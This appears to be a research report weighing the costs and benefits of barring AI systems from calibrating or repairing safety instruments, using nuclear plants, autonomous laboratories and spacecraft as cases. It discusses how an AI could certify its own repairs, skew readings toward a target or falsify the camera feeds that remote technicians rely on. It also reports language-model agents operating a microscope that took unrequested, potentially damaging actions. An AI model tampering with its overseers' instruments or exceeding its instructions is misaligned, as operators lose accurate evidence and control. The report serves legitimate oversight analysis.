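In 2006, EPRI estimated that calibrating a transmitter inside the reactor containment at Sizewell B cost about $3,000 in labour. It added $1,000 for the technicians' radiation dose and $500 for a 1 per cent chance of doing $50,000 of damage. A plant that didn't have to calibrate 100 of its transmitters would save $450,000 per fuel cycle on these three items.

Lost production was far more expensive. Technicians needed about 25 days to calibrate all the transmitters inside the containment, and the plant could not speed this up by sending in more people. British Energy, which ran the plant, wanted to cut its refuelling shutdown to 20 days. Each day without electricity sales cost $1 million, so shortening the shutdown by five days would save $5 million. With a small allowance for accidental shutdowns, the total expected saving was $5.46 million per cycle, more than 90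 per cent of it from avoiding lost production.

Planned calibration can cost more than the technician's fee, the only cost of planned visits in the furnace model, if it takes longer than the machine would otherwise be idle. The Sizewell calibrations were planned years ahead but could still have lost the plant five days of production, because they took longer than the rest of the shutdown was supposed to. Many American plants had already moved the calibrations to periods when the reactor was running, so EPRI expected them to save less than Sizewell. AMS now advertises savings of nearly $1 million a year per plant, from about 100 fewer calibrations each cycle.

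These figures come from a vendor, AMS, which also wrote most of the EPRI report, and the $5.46 million was a forecast. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from the government laboratory PNNL, similarly describes routine recalibration as expensive and slow, with longer shutdowns and more radiation exposure for staff.

Unplanned work at Sizewell also exposed technicians to more radiation. Two technicians who spent two hours on a typical transmitter during a shutdown received a combined dose of 20 microsieverts. If someone discovered a bad calibration after the reactor had restarted, the repeat visit resulted in an average dose of 900 microsieverts, 45 times as much.

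### Errors that technicians introduce

Calibration can also make a good instrument worse. Technicians introduced errors into about 5 per cent of Sizewell's transmitters during a shutdown, and those transmitters needed recalibrating within a couple of months. If under 5 per cent had drifted out of tolerance beforehand, the technicians spoiled about as many transmitters as they corrected. If the share was 10 per cent, the figure in the NRC's draft, they corrected about twice as many as they spoiled.

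Some mistakes affected more than one transmitter. EPRI describes technicians leaving valves partly or fully closed on the narrow pipes that carry pressure to the instruments. Where several transmitters shared a pipe, one such valve could make all their readings wrong. Faulty test equipment could also put the same error into four transmitters whose readings were meant to be compared to catch errors. The readings would then agree, so the mistake might go unnoticed for some time.

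The break-even rule above counts the tampering that the ban prevents but not the mistakes that technicians make. If the nuclear error rate applied to the furnace, 18 visits a year would produce about one bad calibration. Some of those errors would make the thermometer read too high, which wastes output but is safe, and most of the rest would be too small to matter. Even so, the ban has to prevent only 0.56 percentage points of harmful tampering to break even, and one dangerous mistake by a technician every 200 years would nearly cancel that benefit. A fair comparison also needs the AI system's own rate of honest mistakes, which can't be estimated from the nuclear records.

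### Monitoring between visits

Sizewell ran the monitoring and the manual calibrations side by side, and AMS found that their results agreed in 81.8 per cent of cases. In 17.7 per cent, the software flagged a transmitter that turned out to be fine, which means an unnecessary visit but no danger. In about 0.5 per cent, a technician found a bad transmitter that the software had missed. In its *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021), AMS told the NRC that monitoring fails in about 1 per cent of cases and traditional calibration in about 5 per cent.

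The NRC's staff were concerned that these percentages might not show drift shared by a whole group. If every transmitter in a group drifts the same way, the average drifts with them and none stands out. AMS replied that studies of existing transmitters had found drift to be random, with no tendency in one direction. The approved method still requires plants to calibrate at least one transmitter in each group against a known standard at a fixed maximum interval. Sizewell planned to calibrate one of its four safety channels at each shutdown, in rotation, so that no transmitter would go more than eight years without calibration. The British regulator also insisted that human analysts take part in the decisions.

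The software can also check a transmitter only at the pressures it is exposed to. A steady reading in normal operation doesn't prove the transmitter will be accurate at the pressure that should trigger a shutdown. Plants therefore collect readings while the reactor starts up and shuts down, and keep the old schedule for transmitters whose accuracy they still can't establish. Similarly, two furnace thermometers that agree at 190 °C might differ at 200 °C.

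A plant with several transmitters per quantity also loses less production while waiting, since it can often keep running with one out of service. Suppose the furnace had two safety thermometers and the operator allowed it to run on either one. Each would be out of service 7.7 per cent of the time. If they failed independently, both would be out only 0.6 per cent of the time, and the furnace would lose about two days a year instead of 28. The break-even threshold would fall from 0.56 to about 0.04 percentage points. A second thermometer would almost certainly cost less than 26 days of lost production. However, the operator would have to accept running without a cross-check for up to five days at a time, and a fault that disabled both thermometers at once would still stop the furnace.

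American plants were slow to adopt monitoring. The NRC first approved it in 2000 with 14 conditions, but the Department of Energy's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* explains that plants did not take it up because they found a few of the conditions too restrictive and expensive. Even after the 2021 approval, each plant has to apply for a change to its licence. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was discussing a proposal for Units 1 and 2 with the regulator in September 2022, and those reactors became the first in the country to use the approved method. AMS reports that nearly half of the country's 95 plants had hired it by 2025. Applications were still arriving in April 2026, when the NRC released *Callaway, Unit 1, Application To Revise Technical Specifications* (2026), from a plant in Missouri. American plants therefore kept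 paying for calibrations that mostly found nothing for more than twenty years after the regulator first accepted an alternative. A maintenance ban on AI systems could be just as slow to relax if its burden turned out to be greater than the risk justified.

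## What do autonomous laboratories lose?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and each result helps determine the next experiment. These laboratories can run through nights and weekends, so they can lose a lot of working time waiting for a technician. But people still do most of the maintenance, so today's laboratories would lose less from the maintenance ban than the more independent ones that some researchers want to build.

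### The work people still do

In *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation*, Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025) use "care" to mean the work people still do around laboratory robots. Their team, led from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, gives the example of a biologist who wants a robot to add 2 ml of culture medium to every well of a plate. She has to check when the pipetting machine is free and book it. Then she fills tubes with medium, sets them out on the machine with the plate, and writes a program that matches where she put them. People also clean up, restock supplies and deal with errors such as bubbles in a pipette. Ochiai and colleagues argue that this dependence on people limits how many experiments a laboratory can run at once.

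Their remedy is self-maintainability, a laboratory's ability to keep itself in working order as it uses up materials, its equipment wears out and outside events disrupt it. In their design, one software module collects the user's requirements, another tracks the laboratory's contents with cameras and other sensors, and a third sends commands to the machines. A central AI model directs all three. This is a proposal without experimental results, and three of the authors are inventors on RIKEN patents and patent applications that cover it.

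Even the wide form of the ban would allow most upkeep, since refilling a bottle or picking up a dropped tube doesn't calibrate, adjust or repair an instrument. The ban does conflict with the role of the central model, which would plan the experiments, interpret the sensors and decide how to respond when a sensor seemed wrong. If a safety check relied on any of those sensors, the same system would be doing the work and certifying it, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

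Current laboratories are far from maintaining themselves. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new materials overnight with nobody present. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a sleeping graduate student gets an alert, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. The robots can't always recover from such faults by themselves, so the work already has to wait for a person.

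### How long can a laboratory run alone?

*Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) recommends that researchers report a laboratory's operational lifetime, the total time it can run experiments. The paper distinguishes the unassisted lifetime, when nobody steps in, from the assisted lifetime, when people help. Each has a demonstrated value, which the laboratory has achieved, and a theoretical value, which it could reach if, for example, it didn't run out of chemicals.

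Their example is a reactor that runs chemical reactions in tiny droplets. One ingredient went bad within two days, so somebody had to make a fresh batch every other day. Otherwise, the reactor could run for a month without stopping or needing cleaning. Its demonstrated unassisted lifetime was therefore two days, and its demonstrated assisted lifetime was up to a month.

If several jobs each need a person at regular intervals, the unassisted lifetime is the shortest of those intervals:

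T = min(T₁, T₂, T₃, …)

The maintenance ban also limits a laboratory's unassisted lifetime to the time its safety instruments can go without calibration. Suppose the droplet reactor had the furnace's thermometer, which needs calibrating every 20 days. The ingredient would still limit the reactor to two days alone, so the ban would make no difference. But if a robot could prepare the ingredient, the reactor could run alone for a month without the ban and for only 20 days with it. The ban therefore takes away more unassisted running time as laboratories automate the rest of their upkeep.

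A laboratory can also schedule the restricted work for times when somebody has to be there anyway. RoboChem-Flex, a robotic chemistry platform, will not begin a series of experiments until a technician has logged in on site and certified that the vials are in the right places. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected an AI agent to the platform, and the agent raised a reaction's yield from 30 to 59 per cent in a series of 23 experiments over five days. A technician checking the vials could have calibrated a safety instrument on the same visit.

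The operational lifetime doesn't measure the quality of the results. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) distinguishes explicit failures, such as a plate washer that stops and displays an error code, from implicit ones, such as calibration drift, which invalidate results without raising an alarm. People at the bench might notice an implicit failure, but scientists who work through logs and dashboards have less evidence of it, and an unnoticed fault can affect a whole queue of experiments. The review *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) warns that instrument drift and ageing chemicals can quickly degrade the performance of software that assumes constant conditions.

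Under the wide ban, a laboratory could lose good data as well as time. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that an AI system developed by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months. That is about 600 a day. If a dispenser in such a laboratory drifted out of tolerance ten days before the technician's next visit, about 6,000 results would be suspect. The narrow ban would let the AI system check the dispenser every morning, as long as no safety check relied on that dispenser.

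### A microscope with its own version of the ban

One research group has already imposed a similar restriction. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes AILA, the Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant, in which language models write and run the programs that operate an atomic force microscope. *Nature Communications* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2025 as *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*. An atomic force microscope maps a surface by touch, with a fine tip on a flexible arm called a cantilever. A laser reflected off the cantilever shows how far it bends, and piezos, crystals that change length under a voltage, control the movement.

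The team went through the microscope's documentation and divided its operations into two groups. AILA could perform general operations, such as choosing the area to scan and moving the tip. Only trained people could perform critical operations, which included factory calibration, laser alignment, piezo calibration and thermal calibration (which uses the cantilever's natural vibrations to find its stiffness). The concern was accidental damage rather than tampering, since even a small coding error in one of these operations could seriously harm the instrument.

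Mandal and colleagues say the restriction doesn't rule out any experiment, because they chose the general operations so that some combination would cover anything the microscope can do. Their claim is about which experiments are possible, not how many the microscope would complete in a year, and a calibrated microscope could pass all their tests before it drifted enough to need a person. The extra waiting might be short, though, because on many of these microscopes somebody has to fit a new cantilever by hand when the tip wears out, and can realign the laser at the same time.

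They also considered letting AILA propose risky actions for a person to review, but decided against it because the human response would become the bottleneck. They left the option open for future work. Human judgement was slower in a catalysis project that Möller and colleagues cite. People spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes on each, while an AI agent needed about an hour in total and completed experiments twice as fast. But the agent also made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught, and the human team found a catalyst that was more active on average than the ones from two runs of the agent.

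The bottleneck argument is much weaker for calibration than for choosing experiments, because calibrations are rare. If a microscope needed one piezo calibration a month and an expert took 13 minutes to review each, the reviews would take less than three hours a year. The lab would probably lose more time waiting for the expert than on the review.

### How firm was the restriction?

The AILA team enforced its rule by withholding the documentation for critical operations and instructing the models to write only code that the remaining documentation covered. It did not cut off access to the hardware functions, so a model that had learned the commands during training might still have been able to use them. In one test of the safeguards, the team asked AILA to install outside software, and it failed to do so, as intended. That result is reassuring about software installation but is weak evidence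 that the safeguards would prevent calibration.

The models sometimes exceeded their instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, told only to change the cantilever, also made tip movements that could have caused damage. In another case it was asked for an image and a friction measurement and took additional actions. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and suggest that the models may have been acting from memory instead of following the instructions. If so, withholding the manual would do little to prevent it, because the model would be acting on what it already remembers. The models date from 2024, and the best, GPT-4o, completed only 65 per cent of the benchmark tasks, so the rate of such mistakes could be quite different now.

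AILA was allowed to make one kind of adjustment. A feedback loop keeps the tip pressed evenly against the surface, and three numbers called gains determine how strongly the loop reacts to a bump. Experts usually set the gains by trial and error. After somebody loaded a sample with a known grid pattern, AILA took 45 images in 15 rounds and looked for the gains that made the forward and backward scans most alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was between 0.39 and 0.77 in the early scans and rose to about 0.82.

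This improved the images without giving AILA control over the microscope's scale. If the piezo calibration were wrong and every height came out 10 per cent too large, the forward and backward scans would have the same error and could still match perfectly. In another demonstration, AILA estimated the number of layers in a flake of graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, from the flake's height. With a 10 per cent error, ten layers would look like eleven. Tuning the gains could not correct this, because the estimate depended on a calibration that only people were allowed to do.

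A laboratory could copy this division of labour. An AI system could tune an instrument for sharper or faster readings, while people kept control of the numbers that convert its signal into nanometres or degrees. Under the wide ban, even the tuning would have to wait for a person. Tuning can still distort measurements, because badly chosen gains can make the tip skim over a bump and record it as lower than it is.

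### Agents that restored damaged tips

A later study gave AI agents much more freedom to repair an instrument, in this case a scanning tunnelling microscope. The microscope holds a metal tip just above a surface and measures the tiny electric current that crosses the gap. The image depends on the last few atoms of the tip. If the tip ends in two points, for example, every feature on the surface can appear twice. Before taking measurements, an expert often has to recondition the tip by tapping it on the surface or applying a voltage pulse, and this reconditioning can take hours.

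Repairing the tip has unpredictable results. In one run, the agent applied two identical 5-volt pulses, each lasting a thousandth of a second. The first left the tip with several points, and the second sharpened it. A fixed script is therefore not enough, and whoever does the repair has to look at each result before deciding what to try next.

In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to do this on a microscope cooled to 4.5 kelvin. A human expert taught the agents like apprentices. At first they had to ask permission for each action, and they kept notes on what they learned. The software let them use only the controls the researchers had listed, and took new measurements after each change.

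The team then deliberately damaged a tip and left the agent to work without further messages. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, restored the tip in 70.8 minutes. In a second trial with a different tip, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 116 minutes of active operation, even though the mechanism that moves the tip over long distances had jammed, a fault the researchers had described in its instructions.

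To score the images, they used the fact that the atoms in the sample, a crystal of iron and tellurium, form a regular lattice. A mathematical operation called a Fourier transform turns the regular pattern into four bright peaks, and the score measures how far the peaks stand out from the background:

BraggZ = ¼ · Σ (Sᵢ − B) / D

Here Sᵢ is the strength of each peak, B is the median strength of the background and D is its typical variation. In the first trial, the score rose from 20.7 to 295.4. The second trial ended at 79.5, much lower but still well above the starting images in all the runs, which scored between 20.7 and 41.6. The score has no pass mark, so a human expert also inspected the raw images and their Fourier transforms, without relying on the agents' reports, and judged both tips good enough for measurements.

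The crystal works as a reference for this check because physicists already know the spacing of its atoms. The agents did the repair, and a human expert certified it. This separates repair from certification without completely banning AI repair, but it relies on the expert seeing unaltered data.

The wide maintenance ban would have prevented these repairs, but the narrow one would not, because no safety check relied on the tip. If a tip failed at 10 p.m., an agent working at the pace of the first trial would have the microscope running again soon after 11 p.m. Waiting for an expert to arrive at 9 a.m. would add eleven hours, even if the expert worked just as fast. A university group could probably tolerate losing a night's work every few weeks, but such losses would defeat much of the purpose of a laboratory built to run unattended.

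### When the agents needed people anyway

The successes came from two capable models in a few trials. The researchers also gave the second trial's exact instructions to a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, while the mechanism was still jammed, and the model failed. It sent larger and larger movement commands, up to 3,000 steps, and its log recorded no other change in response to the jam. A rule that permits self-repair would therefore have to specify which models may do it, and someone would have to test each new model.

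In another run, the researchers deliberately bent a tip without telling the agent. The agent reported that it could see the lattice, but the operator rejected the claim. The agent kept working until it ran out of techniques, and never recognised that the tip was bent. This looks like an honest mistake, and the human operator couldn't fully restore the tip either. But if nobody had been checking, the laboratory might have started measuring with a damaged instrument because the system that had tried to repair it declared it ready.

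After someone fitted a straight tip, a new agent worked for 222 minutes, found no clean area on the sample and recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead rotated the sample holder by hand, exposing a fresh region, and the agent finished 29 minutes later. Cheng and colleagues think the tip may have been nearly ready before the rotation. If so, the agent mistook a problem with the sample for a problem with the tip, and permission to replace the tip would only have let it discard a good one.

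The jam is the clearest case of a safety restriction limiting what the agent could repair. When the jam first occurred, nobody had told the agent about it, and the agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue. The operator explained the problem and raised the drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a common remedy. The software could have raised the voltage, but the researchers had disabled that control for safety, so the agent could not have applied the remedy even if it had found the cause.

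Access to the voltage probably wouldn't have saved much time, though. The agent hadn't worked out that the mechanism was jammed, so it had no reason to raise the voltage. The increase didn't fully clear the jam either, since another 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. The agent still completed the task, and the expert approved the result. Telling the agent what was wrong may have helped as much as the extra ten volts.

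A case from chemistry is closer to the furnace thermometer. An agent built by Möller and colleagues was adjusting a liquid formulation so that a droplet would meet a surface at an angle of 65° ± 1°. Partway through, it found and corrected a measurement failure, and the angle came down from 71.4° to 67.8°. The wide ban would have delayed this useful work. But the correction also moved the result towards the target, and an agent trying to reach a target has more reason to look for faults in readings that miss it. In this agent's favour, it concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with the available ingredients and recommended changing the formulation, rather than claiming to have reached the target.

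### What is an idle day worth?

The cost of waiting depends partly on how much faster a self-driving laboratory is than the alternative. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed the evidence. Their main measure is the acceleration factor,

AF = n_ref / n_AL

where n_AL is the number of experiments that a laboratory needs to reach a given result when a learning algorithm chooses them, and n_ref is the number needed with some other method. The median was 6. By that figure, a laboratory that misses ten experiments during a day's wait loses as much progress as about 60 experiments chosen the other way.

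The method this figure compares against may be random choice, which is easier to beat than an experienced chemist. Only 40 per cent of the 111 studies of self-driving laboratories that the team examined made any such comparison, and published estimates of how much these laboratories speed up research range from 2 to 1,000 times. The acceleration factor also counts experiments, so it leaves out the time that robots save by working faster or all night. The A-Lab now works through its cycle of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American, but it doesn't necessarily make discoveries that much faster. Its best-known paper, from 2023, needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

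A fixed wait lengthens a single project by a larger proportion in a faster laboratory. Suppose a project would take 600 days by hand. A laboratory that works six times as fast finishes in 100 days, and a five-day wait for a technician stretches this to 105. A laboratory that works 100 times as fast finishes in six days, and the same wait stretches this to 11, making it only about 55 times as fast as working by hand. Over many projects, both laboratories lose the same share of their time, which is 7.7 per cent at the furnace's fault rate of one in 60 days of running. In the faster laboratory, however, that loss would fall on only about one project in ten.

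The price of the equipment gives a rough dollar value for a lost day. In December 2025, the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State. If the system lasts five years, it costs about $26,000 a day, whether or not it is running. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California has a $1 million robotic setup for studying the microbes in cows' stomachs, which would cost about $550 a day over the same lifespan. The $10,000 per lost day in the furnace example falls between the two.

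These figures leave out wages and spoiled materials. One of the droplet reactor's ingredients goes bad in two days, so it would spoil during a five-day wait. The figures also rest on the assumption that the lost time matters. A laboratory that is often idle for lack of good ideas or samples can easily catch up later, but the biotechnology company Recursion, whose robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, could miss more than 300,000 in a day.

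### How often do they stop?

Commercial laboratories publicise their speed, but public figures for downtime are scarce. Ginkgo Automation claims in a brochure that its own support service resolves 80 to 90 per cent of system errors remotely, which suggests that the other 10 to 20 per cent need somebody at the machine. The brochure leaves out how often errors happen and how long repairs take, so nobody can calculate downtime from it.

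Remote repair is compatible with the maintenance ban as long as a person does it. Suppose a safety instrument in the $47 million laboratory develops a fault once in 60 days of running. A person can fix 85 per cent of the faults remotely in an hour, and the rest take a day because someone has to visit. The average delay is then

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 24 ≈ 4.5 hours

and the laboratory loses about 27 hours a year. If its robots could have repaired every fault in an hour, it would have lost six. The ban therefore costs about 21 hours, or roughly $22,000. If an accident would do $50 million of harm, as in the furnace example, the ban has to lower the yearly probability of harmful tampering by only about 0.04 percentage points to be worth that.

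But calibration may need more visits than most repairs. A technician can change an offset from home but can't put a probe into a reference cell without being there. If every fault in the safety instrument required a visit and a day's wait, the laboratory would lose about six days a year and the threshold would rise to about 0.3 percentage points. That is still lower than the 0.56 points for the furnace, where the technician took five days to arrive.

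Remote-controlled robot arms might make some of these visits unnecessary. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) had people use a robot arm to fix three simulated laboratory faults. They steered the arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in any direction, while watching video from a camera on its wrist. The tasks were to finish moving a vial after the robot had stopped halfway, to put back a missing vial holder, and to pick up a fallen vial, which required tilting the arm. The operators tended to finish sooner when separate buttons controlled some of the tilting, but the study was small and the researchers treat its results as exploratory.

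None of the tasks involved calibration, though lowering a probe into a reference cell is a similar movement. Remote control would cut the wait from days to minutes if a technician were on call. But the technician would depend on the laboratory's own camera and robot arm. If the AI system could alter the video or change how the arm responded, it could make the probe appear to be in the reference cell when it was somewhere else. The technician would need a camera and controls that the AI system couldn't influence.

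## What do spacecraft and other remote systems lose?

Engineers cannot travel to a spacecraft to repair it, whereas a technician who repairs a laboratory by remote control can still drive there if the robot arm fails. They have to diagnose each fault from the data that the craft sends back, and they can fix only what a radio command can change. Past repairs suggest that the maintenance ban often does less harm in space than expected from the distances, because the signal's travel time is usually a small part of the wait for a repair. The ban does much more harm when a reading has to be right within minutes.

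### What the delay consists of

Suppose a signal takes time s to travel one way, the engineers and the craft wait a total of w for chances to communicate, and people need time p to understand the fault and prepare the commands. The response delay is then

L = 2s + w + p

The travel time s depends on distance. Radio signals take 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, and 33 to 54 minutes to reach Jupiter. The most distant spacecraft, NASA's Voyager 1, launched in 1977 and reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026 (Gohd, 2026, *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*). A command now takes 24 hours to arrive, and the reply takes another 24.

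The waiting time w depends on antennas and orbits. A Mars rover typically receives its commands in the morning and returns data through orbiters that pass overhead a few times a day. Voyager 1's measurements reach Earth only when a radio antenna in NASA's worldwide Deep Space Network is pointing at the probe, according to Head Topics' *Voyager 1 becomes first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth*. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts communication for a couple of weeks.

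The planning time p is often the longest part. The team for Curiosity, a NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2012, could take more than nine hours to prepare a set of commands, while the signals' round trip took at most 44 minutes. Planners have to check the rover's condition, agree on what it should do, write the commands and test them.

When nobody can visit a spacecraft, fewer repairs are possible. Most spacecraft carry no replacement sensors and have no arm that could install one. If a sensor fails permanently, neither an AI system on board nor a person on Earth can replace it, so the ban makes no difference in that case. The ban matters for repairs that are still possible, such as changing an offset, patching software, switching to a backup or turning on a heater.

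Calibration also needs a reference standard that travelled with the craft. Curiosity's cameras photograph small targets of known colour mounted on the rover, and people on Earth work out the corrections from the pictures. This arrangement is close to what the ban would require. But dust settles on the targets, so the reference changes too.

### Idle hours on Mars

Researchers have also measured how much productivity Curiosity loses when people are kept in the loop. In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (2016), Gaines, Doran and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, studied three of its campaigns, covering 67 Martian days, or sols. They reviewed the daily plans, the operators' reports and the rover's data, and interviewed 13 scientists and engineers. They excluded campaigns in which the rover collected rock samples.

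Much of the lost time came from what the team calls restricted sols. After a drive, the rover photographs its surroundings and sends the pictures to Earth, where planners use them to choose rocks to examine and a route for the next drive. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the time the pictures arrive keeps shifting. If they arrive late in the working day, the planners can't finish a new plan before the rover's next morning unless they work through the night. The rover then has to spend a sol on tasks that don't depend on the pictures, and it mustn't drive away from the place the planners are studying.

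| Campaign | Sols | Planning shifts in restricted periods | Sols with significant progress | Sols with little progress because data after a drive was missing | Unused hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pahrump Hills | 19 | 7 of 9 | 8 | 5 | 72 |
| Artist's Drive | 24 | 4 of 20 | 13 | 4 | 62 |
| Marias Pass | 24 | 4 of 16 | 14 | 3 | 70 |

The last column gives an estimate of how much more campaign work the rover had the energy and waking time to do, which totals 204 hours, or about three hours a sol. Pahrump Hills had the most restricted shifts and the lowest share of productive sols, at 42 per cent compared with 54 and 58 per cent for the other two campaigns. Gaines and colleagues attribute the difference in restricted shifts largely to luck in the campaigns' start dates. That makes the comparison fairer than if the team had chosen the timing, but it covers only three campaigns, over different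 terrain.

The maintenance ban would not cause most of these losses. Curiosity was usually waiting for people to choose rocks and routes, and an AI system could do both under the ban. The study is more useful for estimating how long a maintenance request might wait. Planners often send one plan for a whole weekend, so a fault that appeared just after they sent it could go unanswered until Monday. If faults came once in 60 days of running, as they did with the furnace, a system that waited three days each time would lose about 5 per cent of its working time. The wait could be much longer when the Sun is between Earth and Mars. The study's record of Marias Pass has a gap of 29 sols around one of these periods.

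### A rover that needs less help

JPL later built a prototype, the Self-Reliant Rover, that could do more without instructions. *Pathogen* (Russino, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) describes tests in which scientists gave the rover goals and said how much each was worth. Its software worked out a schedule that achieved as much as possible within the limits on energy and time, and revised it when a drive took longer than expected or something interesting turned up.

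Three scientists from the Curiosity mission used the prototype rover to survey a simulated Martian landscape at JPL, and the team limited their contact with it to match the passes of a real Mars orbiter. The prototype finished in 6 simulated sols, and the team estimated that a rover like Curiosity would have needed 28. In a week, the prototype could survey 11 locations and the Curiosity-style rover only 3. The scientists would sometimes have chosen different observations, but judged that the prototype had surveyed every location well enough.

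The estimate of 28 sols probably makes the gain look more certain than it is. The team didn't run the Curiosity-style survey, but assumed that such a rover could survey at most one location for each round of instructions and would need extra rounds to get past sand. They also restarted the prototype from saved points when its software failed and combined the successful stretches, but a rover on Mars couldn't undo its mistakes this way.

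Most of the gain came from planning, which the ban permits. Two other parts of the design are closer to maintenance, according to JPL. One corrects the rover's estimate of its position. The error in this estimate grows as the rover drives, and people normally remove it by matching the rover's pictures to photographs taken from orbit. The prototype's software was designed to do the matching itself. If a rule kept the rover out of a protected area, its position estimate would be a safety instrument, and even the narrow ban would leave the correction to people. Until they made it, they might have to keep the rover well short of the boundary, with that distance serving as a guard band.

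The other part deals with alarms. A rover on Mars stops when it meets unexpected resistance or slips too far, and waits for people to decide whether it is safe to go on. The cause is usually harmless. The prototype could diagnose the cause and, if it judged the drive safe, adjust the limits for normal wheel behavior and resume. This recovers a lot of lost time, but it also lets the system tasked with finishing the drive decide that an alarm doesn't matter. The maintenance ban wouldn't prevent this, because the sensors and their readings stay the same and only the limits change. To close the gap, the ban would also have to cover the alarm limits.

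Recent research has extended this kind of independence without giving machines much responsibility for their own upkeep. In *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration*, Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues (2025) equipped a rover with geological hypotheses about a field site and the instruments to test them. *AI for Science in Space*, a review by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), found substantial evidence that software can help to interpret data and choose observations. Keeping an experiment valid over a long period, including diagnosing and recovering from faults, still often depends on people, specialised mechanisms or exceptional rescue efforts. Three such rescues show what took the time and whether a machine with more authority could have saved any of it.

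### Ingenuity's dead sensor

Ingenuity, a small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars, carried an inclinometer that used two accelerometers to measure the direction of gravity before take-off. The flight computer needed this measurement to determine which way the helicopter was tilting when it left the ground. By mid-2022, the Martian winter had left Ingenuity without enough energy to stay warm, and its electronics were cooling to about −80 °C at night. During preflight checks, JPL engineers found that the inclinometer had stopped working.

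Before the helicopter reached Mars in 2021, they had already written a patch in case the inclinometer failed, as the chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains in NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction*. The helicopter's inertial measurement unit could also measure the direction of gravity, though somewhat less accurately. The patch intercepted the meaningless data from the inclinometer and replaced it with data from the inertial measurement unit, in the format the inclinometer would have used. The navigation software needed no other change.

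Grip's post appeared on 6 June, according to Universe Today's *Ingenuity has Lost its Sense of Direction, but It'll Keep on Flying*. JPL's controllers confirmed that the patch worked and certified the helicopter to fly. It flew 179 metres the following weekend, as Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022) reports. People diagnosed the fault, authorised the repair and got the helicopter flying within about a week of announcing the problem.

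An onboard system with permission to install the patch might have saved a few days. But the patch is also an example of what the ban is meant to prevent, because it feeds the navigation software readings that appear to come from one instrument but come from another. The engineers had good reason to do this, and they had to judge whether the less accurate sensor was safe enough for take-off. A system rewarded for flying would have an incentive to decide that it was. The engineers could have kept that judgement and still avoided most of the delay if they had decided before launch that the helicopter should switch sensors whenever the inclinometer's data failed a fixed test.

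### Voyager 1's lost memory

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data, though it still received commands and its radio signal still reached Earth. The fault was in one of its three computers, the flight data subsystem, which packages readings from the science instruments and from the sensors that monitor the probe's condition.

Two accounts from the agency show how the time was spent. On 1 March 2024, engineers sent a command to make the computer try different parts of its software, according to NASA (2024). The reply came on 3 March in an unfamiliar format. Engineers began to decode it on 7 March, and by 10 March they knew that it contained a copy of the computer's entire memory. They compared this with an older copy and found that about 3 per cent of the memory was corrupted, probably because a single chip had failed.

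Nobody could repair the chip, so the team moved the code it had held. No free space was large enough for all of it, so they had to split the code into pieces, store them in different places, make sure they still worked together and update every reference to the old location. NASA (2024) reports that the team sent the first part, which handled the engineering data, on 18 April and learned on 20 April that it had worked.

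That was 158 days after the failure. The team took 108 days to reach the command that produced the memory copy, seven days to recognise the reply as that copy and 39 days to prepare the repair. The two exchanges of signals took 45 hours each, or less than four days in total. The team may also have waited for replies to earlier commands, but even 20 such waits would have taken only about 38 of the first 108 days.

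A capable AI system on the probe could in principle have saved most of the five months. With a clean copy of the software and a separate working computer, it could have found the damaged section and moved the code without waiting for Earth. Voyager's 1970s computers couldn't have run such a system, but a future probe's might. The gain would come from full access to the memory and fast analysis. Engineers on Earth could get some of the same benefit if a probe sent them a copy of its memory as soon as its data became unreadable.

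Even the narrow ban would probably forbid an AI system from making this repair on a future probe. Every reading about the probe's condition passes through the data computer, so that computer's software is part of every safety instrument that people on Earth rely on. An AI system that could rewrite the software could control what they see. The risk to people from a probe billions of kilometres away would be tiny, but its operators could lose their only evidence of its condition.

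Most of what the instruments measured during the months of delay is lost, because Voyager 1 sends most of its measurements straight to Earth without recording them. The team sent the command to resume science data on 19 May, and all four instruments were returning usable measurements by 13 June, according to JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024).

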